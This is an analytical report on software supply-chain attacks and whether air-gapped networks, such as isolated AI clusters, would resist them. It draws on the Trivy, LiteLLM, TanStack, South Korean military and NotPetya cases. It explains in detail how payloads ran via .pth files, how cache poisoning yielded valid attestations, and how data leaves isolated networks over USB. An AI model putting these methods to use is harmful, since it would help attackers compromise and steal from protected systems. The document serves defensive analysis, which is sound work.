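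If the attackers had put the miner in the package itself, it would have run on an isolated machine but earned nothing, because this kind of miner gets its work from a server and sends its results back there. ReversingLabs suggests that the attackers could have delivered something worse, such as backdoors or remote-access trojans, which let an outsider operate a machine. Those are worse for connected users, but on an isolated network they would have run without receiving any commands, as SUNBURST would have.

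| Payload | Did the attackers try it? | What it needs from outside | Result on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloader for a miner | Yes | The miner, then a mining server | Fails |
| Theft of environment variables | Yes | A server to receive them | Collects them, but cannot send them |
| Miner inside the package | No | A mining server | Runs, but earns nothing |
| Remote-access trojan inside the package | No | An operator's commands | Runs, but waits |
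| Code that deletes or alters files | No | Nothing | Succeeds within the user's permissions |

An air gap would have stopped everything the attackers tried and most of what commentators feared, but not a self-contained payload, such as code to corrupt training data or saved models. An isolated network would have escaped that kind of damage only because the attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

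A downloader suited the attackers' aim because almost everyone who installs ultralytics has an internet connection, and a small addition to the package is less conspicuous than a whole mining program. An attacker who wanted to damage a particular isolated network would have no reason to depend on a download, knowing it would fail there.

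## Trivy, LiteLLM and TanStack, 2026

In 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole credentials from one project's users and used them to break into the next project. On 19 March it published a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 24 March it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that passes an application's requests to different AI models. In May it published malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, which web developers use, and the malware spread to packages from Mistral AI and others.

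TeamPCP is a cybercriminal group that emerged in late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to it. The police call both men "principal participants" and say they took payment in cryptocurrency (Martin, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, 2026). Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido considers the group not especially sophisticated, but says it was dangerous because it quickly put other people's published techniques to use (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, 2026).

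### How Trivy led to LiteLLM

Aqua Security develops Trivy. In early March, TeamPCP compromised Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code and obtained credentials with write access, according to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026). Aqua noticed and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. On 19 March, they used an Aqua service account, aqua-bot, to publish Trivy 0.69.4, which contained a credential stealer.

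Many projects run Trivy as a ready-made step in GitHub Actions. They usually choose a version of that step by its tag, a label that points to one state of the code. Anyone with control of the repository can point the tag at different code. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attackers did this to 75 of the step's 76 tags. Projects that had deliberately stayed on an old version therefore ran new malicious code under the old tag. Projects that specified the code by its hash would have avoided this. A rule against using recent versions would not have helped an operator who judged a version's age by its tag.

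The stealer searched the memory of build machines for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cloud credentials. LiteLLM's build pipeline automatically installed Trivy as a security check, so the scanner ran in the same environment as the pipeline's PyPI publishing token. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives Trivy only as the suspected origin. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* and BoostSecurity also trace the attack to Trivy, and the five days between the two compromises fit that explanation.

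On 23 March a participant on the oss-security mailing list wrote that the Trivy compromise seemed to be growing. Coopersmith (2026) replied the next day with the news about LiteLLM, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*.

### How long the LiteLLM versions were available

The attackers uploaded both versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release workflow, and the source repository did not contain the malicious code. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) gives most of the times below. The others come from FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), NHS Digital (2026) and Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026).

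| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers publish 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch, a software company, discovers the malware in 1.82.8 |
| 12:30 | FutureSearch warns that 1.82.7 is malicious too |
| 12:44 | Attackers flood the public report on GitHub with automated messages |
| 13:38 | PyPI blocks downloads, according to NHS Digital |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM's staff have deleted both versions |

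LiteLLM gives a much shorter exposure window, about 40 minutes from 10:39, and most later reports repeat it. If that were right, PyPI would have blocked the package at about 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch found the malware. But FutureSearch says it was the first to report the malware to PyPI, so a three-hour window is more likely. LiteLLM also told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check for the malware. A snapshot import at noon UTC would have copied the malicious versions if NHS Digital's account is correct, but not if LiteLLM's is.

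The attackers also interfered with the warning on GitHub by using a maintainer's account to close the report as "not planned", while hundreds of automated accounts posted in the discussion. An operator who glanced at the project's page before approving an import might have thought the maintainers had dismissed the report.

PyPI blocked every version of LiteLLM, including the clean ones (HackerNoon, *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack*, 2026). A mirror that already held an older version could have kept serving it.

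### Why 1.82.8 ran without an import

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in proxy_server.py. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), it ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module, which runs as a shared server for many applications. A researcher who used only other parts of the library would have had the malware on disk without running it.

Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and added a file called litellm_init.pth. Each time Python starts, it reads any .pth files in its installed-packages folder. These files normally tell Python about other folders that hold code, but they can also contain instructions that Python executes. The payload therefore ran whenever anyone started Python in that environment, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM.

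Willison (2026) writes in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the package was enough to trigger the code. Strictly, the payload ran only when the next Python process started, but on most machines that would have happened within seconds or minutes.

The start-up file also led to the attack's discovery. The payload launched another Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. According to Snyk, a FutureSearch engineer named McMahon traced his computer's freeze to the newly installed package. The attackers hadn't intended the repeated launches, and a version without this mistake might have stayed on PyPI longer.

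The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain with a name similar to LiteLLM's. NHS Digital says it also installed a component that survived a reboot, and FutureSearch describes it as spreading through Kubernetes clusters.

LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its build specified exact versions of its dependencies. Some people who had not chosen to install LiteLLM still received the compromised version, because other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, fetched the newest version automatically.

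### Counting the victims

Early estimates were more than 1,000 compromised online services and about 300 gigabytes of data from 500,000 machines, according to Xakep. The Australian police give similar figures for the whole campaign, more than 1,000 organisations and at least 300 gigabytes, but count 500,000 stolen credentials instead of machines. A single build machine can hold dozens of credentials, so the police figure implies far fewer compromised machines.

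Two security companies reported much larger numbers in August. Hudson Rock, which tracks stolen credentials, obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files. It linked 118,829 of the dumps from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK (2026) said it had identified more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 software pipelines.

Help Net Security describes CloudSEK's data as about 434,000 stolen files. That is almost exactly the number of pipelines CloudSEK reports, so CloudSEK probably counted each file as a pipeline. The same pipeline can run many times a day, each time on a fresh machine, and each run could have produced its own file, so the number of distinct pipelines is probably lower. Some files may also have come from the Trivy attack, whose stealer collected the same kind of data from the same kind of machine.

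CloudSEK warns that appearing in the data doesn't prove that an organisation was breached. The data seems genuine, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed it with several of the organisations concerned. According to Xakep, one large American technology company told him that it had replaced its secrets long ago, but when he checked, nearly all of them still worked. Many other files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owners, so nobody can warn them.

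### A compromised scanner on the staging machine

The Australian transfer guidelines require staff to scan everything they import, so an isolated network will normally have a scanner on or near its staging machine. That scanner is also upstream software, with its own developers, build system and credentials. Most packages on a staging machine are only stored there until transfer, but the scanner runs every day on a machine with an internet connection and has permission to read all of them. Its results help determine which packages enter the isolated network.

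Operators also have good reason to update a scanner quickly, because one with old data misses recently discovered problems. A hold period that seems sensible for a charting library is therefore awkward for a scanner. Automatic updates would have brought in Trivy 0.69.4 while it was available.

TeamPCP used Trivy to steal credentials, but could also have used it to falsify scan results or replace files before their transfer to the isolated network. To do either, the attackers would have needed to know only that someone was preparing files for that network.

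A staging machine does not necessarily hold much worth stealing, since downloading from PyPI requires no password. But it may hold tokens for private repositories, logins for vendors' download sites, and perhaps the key the operator uses to sign approved files. If the isolated network admits any file with that signature, a thief who copies the key can approve their own files. The thief would still have to get those files into a transfer, which is easy for malware already running on the staging machine.

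Comparing Trivy's results with those of a second scanner would not necessarily have protected an operator. Help Net Security lists an attack on KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx, among TeamPCP's alleged work, so an operator who used KICS for the comparison could have been relying on two products that the same group had compromised.

Splitting the tasks between two machines gives better protection. One machine downloads the files, records their hashes, and holds the accounts needed for that work. The second, with no internet connection and no secrets, scans the files but can't change them. Before the transfer, a program that shares no code with the scanner checks the files against the recorded hashes. A malicious scanner could still approve a bad package, but it could not send out credentials or alter a file unnoticed. The drawback is that staff have to carry the scanner's updates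 and vulnerability data to the second machine.

The SL5 draft's physically separate staging area is a step towards this arrangement. The draft also requires screening records, which an operator could use after an incident to list everything that Trivy 0.69.4 had passed and scan it again with a different scanner.

### How TanStack's malicious packages got valid attestations

TanStack's libraries are on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript packages. An isolated network might use them for internal web pages that display training runs or manage jobs. On 11 May 2026 the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Each package received two, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted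 Code* puts the uploads between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC and reports that TanStack's other repositories were unaffected.

TanStack used trusted publishing, so there was no permanent npm token to steal. The attackers instead got their code into a job that was entitled to publish. The published accounts describe roughly this sequence:

1. The attackers copied the project's repository and proposed a change from their copy. As at Ultralytics, a workflow with the risky pull_request_target trigger ran their code with access to the project's build cache.
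2. Their code poisoned the cache, and one of the project's own workflows later restored and ran the altered files.
3. The malicious code searched the build machine's memory for an OIDC token, a short-lived statement from GitHub that identifies the repository and workflow of a running job.
4. npm accepted the token as proof of identity and issued a temporary credential for publishing.

The packages carried genuine attestations because GitHub's build service had run a job for TanStack's repository. StepSecurity, a security company quoted by The Hacker News, says the packages met SLSA Build Level 3 and calls the worm the first documented on npm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations.

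SLSA is a framework for grading how well a build process resists tampering. Build Level 3 requires the build service to isolate builds from one another and to prevent a build's own steps from accessing the keys that sign attestations. The attackers didn't need those keys, because their code was part of a job whose output the service would sign an attestation for.

SLSA Level 3 also forbids one build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses. On a strict reading, the TanStack releases did not meet Level 3, even though their attestations were valid. This would have been hard to detect from the attestations, because they don't show where every cached file came from.

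### What an import gate would have decided

A gate that required a valid signature, the right repository and Build Level 3 would have accepted all 84 versions. An operator who admitted well-attested packages without waiting would have let these versions in before harmless packages that had no attestation.

A stricter gate might also check which branch and workflow produced a package. It is less clear whether this would have worked, because accounts of the last steps differ. Endor Labs, another security company, says a commit outside any of the project's branches triggered the workflow run, and that TanStack's settings trusted the whole repository instead of one protected branch and one workflow file. If the attestation recorded such a commit, a gate that accepted only the main branch would have refused the package. StepSecurity says the versions came through the project's normal release pipeline.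 A poisoned cache can affect an ordinary release from the main branch, and in that case the attestation would have looked right in every field.

Comparing the packages with their source would have been more reliable. The malicious versions contained a large scrambled file called router_init.js and a new dependency hosted on GitHub. The attestation helps because it identifies the exact source to compare against.

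An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The maintainers deprecated the compromised versions within an hour, and npm removed the files later that evening. Deprecation only makes npm print a warning, so a mirroring tool that ignored it could have copied the packages until npm removed them.

### The spread to Mistral AI and others

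The malware was a worm. On an infected machine, it looked for an npm token that worked without a second login factor, listed the same maintainer's other packages, and published infected versions of them. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that the attackers called the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud and that it had been active since 29 April. The name refers to Shai-Hulud, a worm that infected more than 180 npm packages in 2025. Eriksen says TeamPCP copied that worm and that there is no sign the group made the original.

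OX Security counted more than 170 affected packages across npm and PyPI. Together they had over 518 million downloads, according to The Hacker News, but this figure measures their popularity, and most of those downloads will not have been of a malicious version. The victims included UiPath, OpenSearch, Guardrails AI and Mistral AI. Mistral said its investigation pointed to an affected developer's device.

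LiteLLM avoided the malware this time because its software sends requests directly to Mistral's service and doesn't use Mistral's Python library, according to LiteLLM's incident notice (2026).

The infected packages started their malware in different ways, most of which needed an internet connection. TanStack's infected versions listed an optional dependency, hosted on GitHub, whose installation script ran the payload. npm could not have fetched that dependency inside an isolated network. Since npm skips optional dependencies it can't install, the installation would probably have succeeded and left the payload on the disk without running it.

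The malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages ran a script before installation, which tried to download a program called Bun to run the rest of the malware. The malicious versions of mistralai and guardrails-ai on PyPI ran when a program imported them, then tried to download data-stealing malware. Without an internet connection, these downloads would have failed.

Microsoft found that the stealer downloaded by mistralai also had a one-in-six chance of deleting everything on a machine that appeared to be in Israel or Iran. An isolated machine would not have received the deletion code, because it was in the downloaded part.

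The TanStack malware created an access token and checked every minute whether the owner had revoked it. If so, it deleted the user's home directory. On an isolated machine it could not have created the token, so the check would probably never have started. If it had, a carelessly written script might have treated the failed connection as a revoked token and deleted the files.

### LiteLLM's second compromise, October 2026

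On 21 October attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Like 1.82.8, version 1.107.0 used start-up files to run whenever Python started.

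LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March. The team released through a private repository and trusted publishing, signed the container images, and allowed only an account tied to a particular office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But that same week the team had relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could release fixes every day.

LiteLLM's later analysis traced the attack to a leaked master key, as The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) also reports. Early reports had suggested a recently patched flaw in an internal system. Somebody had put the key, which was for an experimental system, in a public repository in May. Staff noticed and marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, the attackers used it to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then those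 of two engineers. They started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a signature check would have accepted it. A careful provenance check might have rejected it. The build records for the container image listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, while the real repository is BerriAI/litellm. Software that compares names exactly would have refused the image, though a human reviewer could easily have missed the hyphen. The official source of version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, so rebuilding from it would have produced a clean package.

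The official container image, which had been the safe choice in March, carried the malware in October. Anyone who requested the image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" during those hours got the malicious one. Switching to the image because of the March attack would not have protected an operator in October unless they had also pinned it to a specific version.

### The three questions for each machine

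Whether these versions would have entered an isolated network depended mostly on timing. A snapshot of PyPI at 03:00 UTC would have missed both LiteLLM attacks. A snapshot at noon would have collected the October version, and the March versions too if PyPI blocked them as late as NHS Digital says. Whether the malicious code would run, and what it could do, differ so much between the staging machine and the isolated network that the table covers each separately. Its entries are inferred from the published descriptions, assuming that the isolated network has no outward route, including DNS.

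| Malicious version | What starts it | On the staging machine | On the isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Running a scan | Runs at the next scan and sends out secrets | Runs if staff also scan inside, but can't send anything |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Importing the proxy module | Steals secrets if someone tests the proxy | Runs for users of the proxy, but can't send anything |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Starting Python after installation | Steals secrets if someone installs it | Runs, can't send anything, and may exhaust the memory |
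| TanStack packages | Installing an extra package from GitHub | Steals secrets if a tool installs the packages to find their dependencies | Probably doesn't run |
| mistralai 2.4.6 on PyPI | Importing the library | Downloads the stealer if someone tests the library | Runs, but can't download the stealer |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Starting Python after installation | Steals secrets if someone installs it | Runs, but can't send anything or fetch more tools |

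Only Trivy would have run on the staging machine during a normal import. The others would have run only if somebody installed or tried out the package there. An operator who only copied files from PyPI and npm, and tested them on an offline machine, would have avoided the others at this stage.

An isolated network might well have LiteLLM. People mostly use it to reach online services, but it can also pass requests to models that run locally, and other packages may install it as a dependency. The memory fault in 1.82.8 would then have done more harm than the theft. If the malicious version was on a machine in a training cluster, starting Python could have used up the memory and stopped every job on that machine, though staff would at least have noticed.

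The malware could also have spread through Kubernetes inside an isolated cluster, because a stolen Kubernetes token works within the cluster that issued it even without internet access. It could have moved from a researcher's job to other machines, but it could not have sent out any data it found there.

On the staging machine, an operator can limit theft by allowing outgoing connections only to approved sites. This would have blocked uploads of the data stolen through LiteLLM in March, because they went to a domain with no legitimate use. It is weaker against the TanStack malware, which could upload stolen data to GitHub if its first route failed. A staging machine often needs GitHub to download software, and a rule that permits the site by name doesn't distinguish downloads from uploads.

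TeamPCP got from Trivy to LiteLLM in five days by picking out one useful token, though credentials stolen from a staging machine might still have gone unused among the hundreds of thousands of other files. In October, the attackers were trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours, according to The Vanguard USA. If a stolen credential had allowed changes to the operator's private repository or list of approved packages, the attackers could have used the next routine transfer to put their own code into the isolated network.

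An operator who finds one of these versions on the staging machine should therefore stop transfers first. With the TanStack malware, the operator also has to disconnect the machine and copy its disk before revoking any tokens, because revoking them could make the malware delete the files that investigators need. Any file that has passed through the machine since the infection is suspect. The operator can check such files against their upstream originals, but only from another machine and with hashes from a source that the compromised machine could not change.

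## The South Korean military network, 2016, and a linked-network intrusion, 2023

In two South Korean cases, attackers on the internet got into a network that its owner kept separate. In August 2016 they reached the military's intranet through a server that distributed antivirus updates. In March 2023 they entered an organisation's internal network through the product that linked it to the organisation's internet-facing network. Neither network was air-gapped in the strict sense at the time, because data could cross without anyone carrying it.

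### The antivirus server

Antivirus software needs new data almost daily. In a large organisation, a central server usually downloads the updates from the vendor and passes them to a program on each computer, which installs them with high privileges. Whoever controls that server can install software on every computer that relies on it.

South Korea's military had such a server on the internet side of its systems. News reports called it the "vaccine routing server" because Koreans call antivirus software "vaccine". Around 20,000 military computers were reportedly connected to it, according to Arsene's *South Korea Cyber Command Hacked via "Vaccine Routing Server"* (2016).

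Choi summarises the military prosecutors' findings about the attack in *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*. The attackers first broke into the company that supplied the antivirus software and collected certificates and source code. After analysing these, they broke into the military's antivirus server on the internet side and into the Defense Integrated Data Center, where information from the army, navy and air force comes together. From there they spread malware to servers and PCs on the intranet through a point where the two networks met.

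Choi's summary doesn't explain what the attackers did with the stolen material. The source code would have helped them find flaws in the server, and Kim Jin-pyo, a member of parliament, said the malware seemed to have exploited one. The certificates might have let them sign files as the vendor, so that each computer accepted them. In that case, the attackers could have added the malicious code at the military's server, leaving the vendor's own updates clean. Business Insider reports instead that the attackers embedded themselves in the vendor's software. Comparing a mirror's files with the vendor's copy would have exposed only a change made at the military's server.

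Accounts also differ on how the two networks were connected. Rhee Cheol-hee, another member of parliament, blamed a connector that should have been removed "immediately after maintenance work", while Business Insider describes a single computer plugged into both networks. The government blamed the way contractors had built the system. In October 2017 it sued the network contractor and the antivirus supplier for 5 billion won, claiming that they had joined servers on two networks that they should have kept separate, and that they had failed to report the hack after the police's cyber bureau notified them of it. The government lost the case in August 2020, so its account remains an allegation.

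North Korean groups have continued to break in through suppliers. The Korean National Police Agency's *북한의 케이(K)-방산업체 해킹 공격 규명 및 보호조치 실시* (April 2024) described break-ins at less protected subcontractors, where attackers stole server accounts and used them to spread malware inside defence companies. Some victims did not know about the attacks until the police contacted them.

### How the official account changed

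The scale of the 2016 theft took a year to come out. The table's first entry comes from Arsene and from *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month* (Paganini, 2016). The December figures come from *N Korea denies involvement in cyberattack against South's military* (Gamel, 2016) and from Arab Times. The April claims come from *North Korean hackers accessed 'war plans' detailing US military response to conflict* (IBTimes UK, 2017), and the last two entries come from *North Korea stole classified data* (Korea JoongAng Daily).

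| Date | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Early October 2016 | Kim Jin-pyo and officials | There was malware on the antivirus server, but no intranet computers were affected and theft was unlikely |
| 6 and 7 December 2016 | Defence Ministry | The attack on 4 August infected 3,200 computers, including 700 linked to the intranet and one that the minister used; the attackers got some military documents |
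| April 2017 | Anonymous officials | The malware infected 5,000 computers or more, and the attackers saw parts of a war plan, OPLAN 5027 |
| May 2017 | Ministry investigators | North Korea was probably responsible; they did not reveal what it took |
| October 2017 | Rhee Cheol-hee | The attackers took 235 gigabytes, including OPLAN 5015, the newest plan for all-out war, and OPLAN 3100, for local provocations |

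Kim thought the intranet's data was safe because the infected server had no direct connection to the intranet. His inference would have been sound if the separation had worked as designed, but the attackers had found a connection that wasn't supposed to exist.

The number of infected computers remains uncertain. IBTimes UK reports that the ministry admitted to roughly 2,000 infected internet computers and 700 on the intranet, which is 500 fewer than the ministry's total. Kaspersky Lab, a security company, put the number at around 3,000, according to IT Voice's *Kaspersky Lab connects cyber-attack on South Korean military with ATM theft*. The reports of different war plans don't necessarily conflict, since the attackers could have taken both OPLAN 5027 and a successor, OPLAN 5015.

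The 235-gigabyte figure comes from documents that the ministry gave Rhee, according to Courthouse News. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the ministry declined to comment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of South Korean government computers (2016)* says that South Korean officials "confirmed" the theft of more than 200 gigabytes, which overstates what was public.

The ministry apparently didn't know what most of the data was. It had listed the contents of only 53 gigabytes, or 10,700 documents, according to Gizmodo's *North Korea Reportedly Hacked US South Korean War Plans* (2017). Choe (2017) writes in *North Korean Hackers Stole U.S.-South Korean War Plans, Lawmaker Says* that nearly 300 of the stolen documents were classified as confidential, a lower level of classification. Nobody could say whether the attackers also took top secrets.

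The ministry traced the attack to an internet address in China that North Korean hackers had used before. North Korea denied involvement, and a North Korean website said that real hackers would never expose their addresses. The address alone would be weak evidence, because attackers can route traffic through other people's machines, but military prosecutors and Kaspersky both found similarities to earlier malware.

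If the figure of 235 gigabytes is roughly right, the connection carried a lot of data out as well as malware in. The torchtriton binary's method, which hid fewer than 200 bytes in each DNS query, would have needed more than a billion queries to move that much data.

### The linked networks of 2023

*DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023), a joint advisory from South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) and Britain's NCSC, describes the later intrusion. The unnamed target had an internet-facing network and an internal business network. A linking product with a server on each side synchronised data between them. The product is a kind of cross domain solution, so the connection was deliberate, unlike the one in the military's network.

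The attackers first added a script to an article on a news outlet's website that attacked only visitors from certain internet addresses. Someone at the target opened the article on an internet-connected computer with MagicLine4NX, a security authentication program, installed. The script used a flaw in the program to run malicious code on the computer, which then connected to the attackers' server and gave them remote control.

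From that computer they exploited a second flaw, a previously unknown one in the linking product, to get into its internet-side server. They then used the product's synchronisation function to copy malware to the business-side server, and from there infected a business PC.

The malware on that PC had two command-and-control addresses. The first was the linking product's business-side server, which was to relay messages, and the second was a server on the internet. The attackers had evidently planned for a machine that couldn't reach the internet directly. But the linking product's security policy blocked the first message the malware tried to send out through it. NIS and NCSC say that large amounts of internal information could otherwise have leaked.

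The advisory seems to contradict this when it says the malware "was able to exfiltrate initial beacon data". A beacon is a short message that malware sends to report to its makers. The quoted sentence probably describes what the malware was built to do, since the next sentence says the beacon failed to get out.

The code entered the internal network and ran there, but the policy blocked its outbound message. The policy offered little assurance, because it was a software setting in a product in which the attackers had already found an unknown flaw, and a second flaw might have let the message out. An inbound data diode would have stopped the message whatever the software did, but the malware might still have come in with the synchronised files.

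In this case, unlike the earlier ones, the malicious code travelled through the linking product, which was trusted to transfer files. MagicLine4NX was a genuine program with a flaw, and the attackers needed only to find a computer that had it. Nobody had tampered with the program, so an import review looking for malicious code would have approved it.

NIS and NCSC also describe the compromise of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, which came to light the same month. In that case the attackers did tamper with the product, which reached 3CX's customers in a signed installer. The Windows version waited at least seven days, then downloaded a list of the attackers' servers from GitHub and contacted one of them. On an isolated network, it could not have got past that download.

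### Whether the cases count against air gaps

Neither case is evidence that an attacker can take remote control of machines behind a true air gap, because both networks had a connection to the outside and the attackers used it.

These cases are better evidence about how well separation survives in practice. The military's intranet was supposed to be separate, and people kept citing that separation to reassure the public for weeks after the attackers had crossed into it. A forgotten maintenance connector could also turn up in an AI company's isolated cluster, where contractors replace hardware and install drivers. *A Study on the hacking countermeasures in Military security* (Kim and Park, 2017), whose co-author Kim worked at army headquarters, criticises "blind faith" in the military's internal network and calls for stricter control of outside contractors and of the points where the network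 meets the internet.

Products that keep networks apart have failed elsewhere too. *Since the Hacking of Sony Pictures* (Cha, 2018), a paper by a researcher at the security company AhnLab, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in network separation software at a South Korean financial institution in February 2017. The software separated the networks logically, using rules in a program instead of separate equipment. Such a program is itself upstream software and needs updates.

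An operator has to keep checking for connections between the two networks, particularly after maintenance, instead of relying on a diagram from when the network was built. The check has to cover servers that do the same job on both sides of the boundary. Update servers are the obvious place for a shortcut, because both networks need the same files every day and copying them by hand is tedious.

A strict air gap would have changed the 2016 attack a great deal but might not have kept the malware out. If staff had carried antivirus updates on a disk from the internet-side server to a second server inside, the attackers would still have controlled the staging machine and could have added a malicious file to the next transfer. If the stolen certificates let them sign that file as the vendor, the intranet's computers would have installed it. A long hold period would have been as impractical for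 antivirus data as it is for a vulnerability scanner.

But the attackers could not have browsed the intranet and picked out war plans. They would have had to decide beforehand what the malware should search for, without knowing how the machines were set up or where files were kept. They would also have needed a way to get the files out.

A separate update server on the internal network helps only if it doesn't trust the outside server. It should use different passwords and check each file against hashes that staff obtained from the vendor by another route. That check might still have failed in 2016, because the attackers had also broken into the vendor.

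### How stolen data gets back out

Spies have found ways to get data out of networks with no outside connection. The security company ESET (2021) studied all 17 publicly known malware frameworks built for air-gapped networks. A framework here is a set of malware components that together give attackers a channel across the gap. All 17 used USB drives to carry data in and out.

SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* explains how the channel usually works. The attackers infect an internet-connected computer with malware that places harmful files on any USB drive plugged into it. When the same drive is plugged into an isolated machine, the malware installs itself, often through a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files. It gathers documents and hides them on the drive. When the drive returns to the first computer, that computer sends the documents to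 the attackers. Some frameworks also use the drive to carry commands to the isolated machine, which gives the attackers slow two-way communication with it. In other cases, someone on site handles the drives.

ESET found no evidence that any of the frameworks used sound or electromagnetic signals to cross the air gap, so an operator with limited time has reason to worry about drives first.

The count ends in 2021 and covers only frameworks that someone had discovered or leaked. The oldest sample dates from 2005, but nobody described that framework publicly until 2014. ESET included only malware that created an offline channel to its makers, so it would have left out code that arrived in an update and needed no channel. All 17 frameworks targeted Windows, whereas AI clusters mostly run Linux.

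A spy who gets an infected update into an isolated network still has to get the stolen data out. The malicious quillplot release, for example, collects a researcher's access keys inside the network but can't send them anywhere. To get them out on a USB drive, it would first have to spread from the researcher's machine to the one where staff plug in the transfer drive. It would then have to hide the keys on the drive, and other malware on the staging machine would have to find them and send them on. A single malicious package could both hide the keys and send them on if staff also installed it on the staging machine.

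All of this depends on the drive going back out. If transfers go only inward, the keys stay inside however well the malware works. An operator can arrange this with write-once discs that never leave the isolated side, or with an inbound data diode. A network with a diode isn't strictly air-gapped, but it may be harder to steal from than an air-gapped network whose staff carry the same USB stick back and forth.

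ESET advises disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning drives before they are inserted, and preventing programs from running directly off a drive. The last measure defeats many of the known frameworks, but it doesn't stop a package that staff copy from the drive into the mirror and then deliberately install. Cleaning a drive before it goes in also doesn't remove stolen files it may carry out, so a reusable drive needs cleaning in both directions.

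Most networks have to export data as well as import it. Researchers need to take out results, charts and error logs, and an AI company must eventually take out a model if it wants to sell access to it. Each export gives an attacker a possible way to get data out. People also create other ways out. In 2009, seven years before the attack on the intranet, a South Korean officer used an unsecured USB stick to download material on OPLAN 5027, and hackers based in China may have obtained it, according to IBTimes UK.

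Most of the frameworks seem to have become inactive soon after their public exposure, probably because their makers abandoned them. According to SecurityWeek, ESET also raised the possibility that they stayed active but went undetected because the antivirus software on the isolated machines was out of date. An operator who wants to rule that out has to keep importing antivirus updates, the channel the attackers used in 2016.

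## Updates that do damage without outside contact

An air gap offers little protection against code that only has to break something, because sabotage, unlike spying, doesn't require getting data out of the isolated network. NotPetya, the best-known example of destruction through an update, did depend on outside contact. The malware spread through the Ukrainian accounting program M.E.Doc in June 2017, but the M.E.Doc update contained only a backdoor, and NotPetya itself followed five days later on a command from outside.

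### How M.E.Doc's update server delivered NotPetya

Companies use M.E.Doc to deal with Ukraine's tax system. About 80% of Ukrainian businesses had it in 2017, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, by Cisco's security research group Talos. Cisco sent investigators to the vendor.

Attackers put a backdoor into the updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June for M.E.Doc, an accounting program. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) describes how it hid its traffic. M.E.Doc regularly checked the vendor's server for updates, and the backdoor sent messages to the same server in the same form, so they looked like update checks to anyone watching the network. The messages contained email passwords and the official registration numbers of the companies whose accounts were on the machine, so the attackers could tell whose computer it was. The backdoor also looked for commands in the server's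 replies.

On 27 June somebody used an administrator's stolen password to log in to the update server and set it to forward requests to a machine the attackers controlled. The forwarding lasted from about 09:12 to 12:31 UTC, and Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside those hours. Both companies believe the attackers used the backdoor to start NotPetya, because the way it started on the first machines matches one of the backdoor's six commands. A machine that was switched off during those three hours would not have received the command, although Dark Reading's *Updates to NotPetya Lead to Server Seizure at Ukrainian Software Firm* claims that "any machine that updated was hit".

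Once it was running, NotPetya needed no more instructions, because its makers wanted to destroy whatever it reached. SUNBURST's operators, by contrast, had to study each victim and decide what to take. Tom's Hardware's *Backdoored Automatic Updates Amplify NotPetya's Destruction* reports that NotPetya spread through Windows file sharing and used EternalBlue, an exploit from the US National Security Agency. It then overwrote the part of the disk that starts the operating system and encrypted files, according to SecurityWeek's *NotPetya Operators Accessed M.E.Doc Server Using Stolen Credentials*. The malware demanded $300 in bitcoin, but its makers had done what they could to prevent recovery.

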